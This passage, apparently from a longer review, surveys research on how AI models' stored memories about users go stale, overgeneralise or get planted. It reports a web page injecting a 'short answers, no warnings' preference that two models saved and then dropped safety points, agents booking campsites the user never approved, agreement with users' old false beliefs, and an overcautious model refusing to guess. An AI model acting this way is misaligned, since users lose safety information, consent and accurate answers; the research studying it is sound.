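An assistant can also make the opposite mistake of letting a note override what the user has said or needs to know. *HorizonBench* can't detect when an assistant infers a change that never happened in a real person's life, because its software decides what each user wants.

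Sometimes the user never expressed the stored preference. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes an assistant that suggests audiobooks read by their authors instead of by celebrities. The user ignores the suggestion and asks when their passport expires, but the memory software still records a preference for author narration, and a model later cites it as the reason for a choice. In another case, an assistant offers to book campsites automatically whenever places become available, and the user never agrees. With only that offer in memory, all three agents tested went ahead with a booking. These are single cases, so they can't show how common the problem is.

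An assistant can also apply a genuine preference too broadly. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested five models on 100 everyday questions in which a saved fact about the user creates a risk, such as where to put a generator when the user has an attached garage. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the questions and listed the points any good answer had to include, such as the danger of carbon monoxide. A second AI model checked this material, and Cahyono reviewed it. Cahyono then added one line to the assistant's memory, saying that the user prefers short, simple answers.

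| | Answers missing a critical point, no such note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

Between 78% and 96% of the deficient answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Dana might have asked for short answers once because she was reading them on a ladder, and she might never learn what later answers left out because of that request. Short answers don't have to be dangerous, though. Gemini kept the warning about distance in one 23-word reply about the generator.

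Cahyono also tested remarks that come with no request. In a chat about something unrelated, such as a dinner menu, the user says that they get anxious and are hopeless with numbers and forms. The models recorded this in their notes in 78% to 100% of trials, often as a general trait. GPT-6 Luna, for example, recommended "gentle, reassuring language" in its note. In later answers on other subjects, four of the five models missed critical points more often than they did with no earlier chat. But when Cahyono compared these answers with ones given after the same chat without the remark, the increase was clear only for DeepSeek. So there is good evidence that models turn one remark into a trait, but weaker evidence that this makes their answers worse.

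Other people can plant preferences too. When a web page contained a line telling AI assistants that the user wanted very short answers without warnings, Gemini and DeepSeek saved it as the user's own wish every time they summarised the page, while Claude Haiku 5.5 never did. After saving it, Gemini missed a critical point in 93% of its answers and DeepSeek in 84%.

Telling the models not to leave out important information mostly led them to say that they had left something out. Four of the five models restored more of the missing content when they listed the essential points before receiving the user's profile and only then adapted the answer.

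Old beliefs, like old preferences, can distort an assistant's answers. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions with and without a remembered user remark that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a recollection of learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fell from 56% accuracy to 40% when such remarks were included. A user who once believed something false will find it harder to learn the truth from an assistant that keeps agreeing with the old belief, which is a form of lock-in.

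### People treated as fixed types

For *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), Guo, He and Quan interviewed 14 people who used AI companions or role-play characters, eight of them specifically about memory. Several complained that a companion had formed an idea of them and stuck to it. One user's companion treated them as "introverted" in every situation, though they were sometimes outgoing. Another user said, "Even when I express myself openly, he still thinks I am very guarded." A third had often confided in a companion, and it inferred that she wanted a listener, not advice.

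Some of these complaints aren't about change. A note that a user is "introverted" would be too broad even if it never went out of date, because of the ordinary variation within people described earlier.

Other complaints were about companions acting on old information. Two days after one user had been in a low mood, the companion asked "are you okay?" while the user was happily singing karaoke. Another user asked for something iced to cool down, and the companion repeated an old reminder to avoid cold drinks. "He does not respect my current choice," the user said. A user would have preferred the companion not to remember a passing mood at all, but said "if it has to be remembered, one week is enough."

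Participants also complained about forgetting. They liked it when a companion remembered a shared activity, and one was annoyed at having to repeat instructions. There were too few participants to show how common these views are, but the interviews suggest that few people would like an assistant that regularly wiped everything it remembered.

### Notes about the person as they are now

Most memory systems store what a user said and leave the model to work out later what it implies. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing beliefs about what the user is like now instead. Each record contains a claim, the evidence for it, the situations it applies to, and whether it is active, superseded or retracted. One of Dana's records might read "trains on weekday evenings; said so in March; ordinary working weeks; superseded in September". A claim is retracted when the user asks the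 assistant to stop using it, even if it is still true.

The design uses a standard two-step rule for updating beliefs. The system first allows for the possibility that the person has changed since the last conversation. It then adjusts its beliefs according to how well the new remark fits each possibility.

Suppose the assistant assigns a 95% probability in March to Dana liking to train in the evening, and that 10% of people switch such habits, in either direction, within six months. By September, before she says anything new, the probability should be 86% (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). She then mentions her evening call-outs. If people who train at other times are four times as likely as evening trainers to mention this, the odds move from 86:14 to 86:56, and the probability should drop to 61%. A system that assumed people never change would still start from 95% in September and drop only to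 83%.

This rule expresses the assumption that people can change as a number, here 10%, which allows for change in either direction. The rule would also make the assistant gradually less sure of a note saying that Dana doesn't drink. If the number is too low, the assistant trusts old notes for too long, and if it is too high, the assistant keeps doubting things that are still true.

*HabitusMem* uses examples to train a language model to write the records, instead of calculating these probabilities. On two benchmarks, one of which includes changing preferences and requests to forget, it did better overall than the other memory systems Lu and colleagues tested.

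Another approach is to store the change itself. *TRANSMEM* (2026) presents a system that records the old preference, the new one, the reason for the change and the date it took effect. A search that finds the note about Dana's gym can then follow a link to the record of what replaced it. The system got the best overall scores on two benchmarks, but it beat the next-best system by at most 4.84 points. It also waits to check possible signs of change until it has collected several, which prevents some false alarms but could delay its response to a single important remark.

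Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMEM, that checks old notes whenever new information arrives. It decides whether each relevant note still holds, is out of date, needs replacing or has become uncertain, and searches for notes that the change might affect indirectly. A remark about evening call-outs would prompt it to reconsider the note about the gym. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model in both cases, CUPMEM raised the overall score on their benchmark from 8.7% to 68%. Most of the gain came from recognising changes and rejecting outdated assumptions. CUPMEM acted on a change unprompted in only 32% of same-subject cases and 43% of knock-on cases, less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro did without it.

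### Asking

All these systems depend on software noticing the change. An assistant that isn't sure can instead ask, "Do you still train in the evenings?" Whether the question is worth the interruption depends on how likely the assistant is to be wrong and how bad a mistake would be. If the assistant is 61% sure and a bad fitness plan would waste ten minutes of Dana's time, going ahead without asking wastes about four minutes on average (0.39 × 10), while answering takes her a few seconds. If it is 95% sure and choosing a playlist, it should choose one without asking.

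Guo, He and Quan wrote a set of instructions, called Reconsider, that lets a model ask the user before relying on stored information. For each stored item, the model checks whether it still holds, whether the user permits its use, whether it would improve the reply, whether this is the right moment to use it, and how much the evidence supports. It then ignores the item, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks the user first. If an old note conflicts with what the user says now, the model follows the current statement.

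The researchers compared replies from five models with and without these instructions, using 80 invented scenarios and two AI judges. No human users judged the replies. Overall, one judge preferred the Reconsider replies to the ordinary ones by 15 percentage points and the other by 23, but the benefit was unclear for the GPT and Claude models. Part of the benefit came from the instructions' general advice about conversation. When the researchers used two of the models to compare Reconsider with a version that kept this advice but removed the parts about memory, Reconsider's lead shrank to about 6 and 8 points.

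The instructions sometimes made a model too cautious. One user mentioned sleeping badly because of "that thing", and the history contained two likely causes, a delayed project and a lease renewal. In the ordinary reply, the model named both and asked which one the user meant. In the Reconsider reply, the model said it couldn't guess and asked the user to explain. Both judges found the Reconsider reply less helpful.

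### Correcting and removing notes

Users can correct some mistakes themselves. ChatGPT lets them review, update and delete its memories, according to Dash and colleagues. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, report that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can switch memory off, or look through what the assistant has kept and remove individual items. They can also start a temporary chat (called an incognito chat in Claude), which won't contribute to later memory. But they have to choose this before the conversation begins, and people in a crisis may not think of it.

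Xu and colleagues asked 146 people about times when they had wanted an AI to forget something, and collected 179 incidents. People wanted it to forget things like health problems, traumatic events, harsh judgements of themselves, and moments of shame, loneliness or despair. Some had said more than they meant to because they were distressed, short of sleep or drunk. Many had needed to share the information to get help, but didn't want the assistant to keep it afterwards. Some had deleted things repeatedly and still weren't sure they were gone.

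The researchers' remedy, FENCE, lets people decide in advance which of 15 kinds of information the assistant should never carry forward. The software detects conversations that contain this information and keeps them out of memory, though the assistant can still use what the person says at the time. Fifteen people who tried FENCE in a single session found it easier to use and more trustworthy than deleting notes afterwards.

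A rule like this protects people from notes about a past crisis, but it also blocks notes about their recovery. If Dana excluded health information, the assistant would never store that she once had a drinking problem or that she has stopped drinking. When she next asked for ideas for a colleague's leaving party, it might suggest a wine bar, as it would to anyone else. Dana has been sober for five years and might like that, but someone who relapsed last month might prefer an assistant that remembers their drinking problem.
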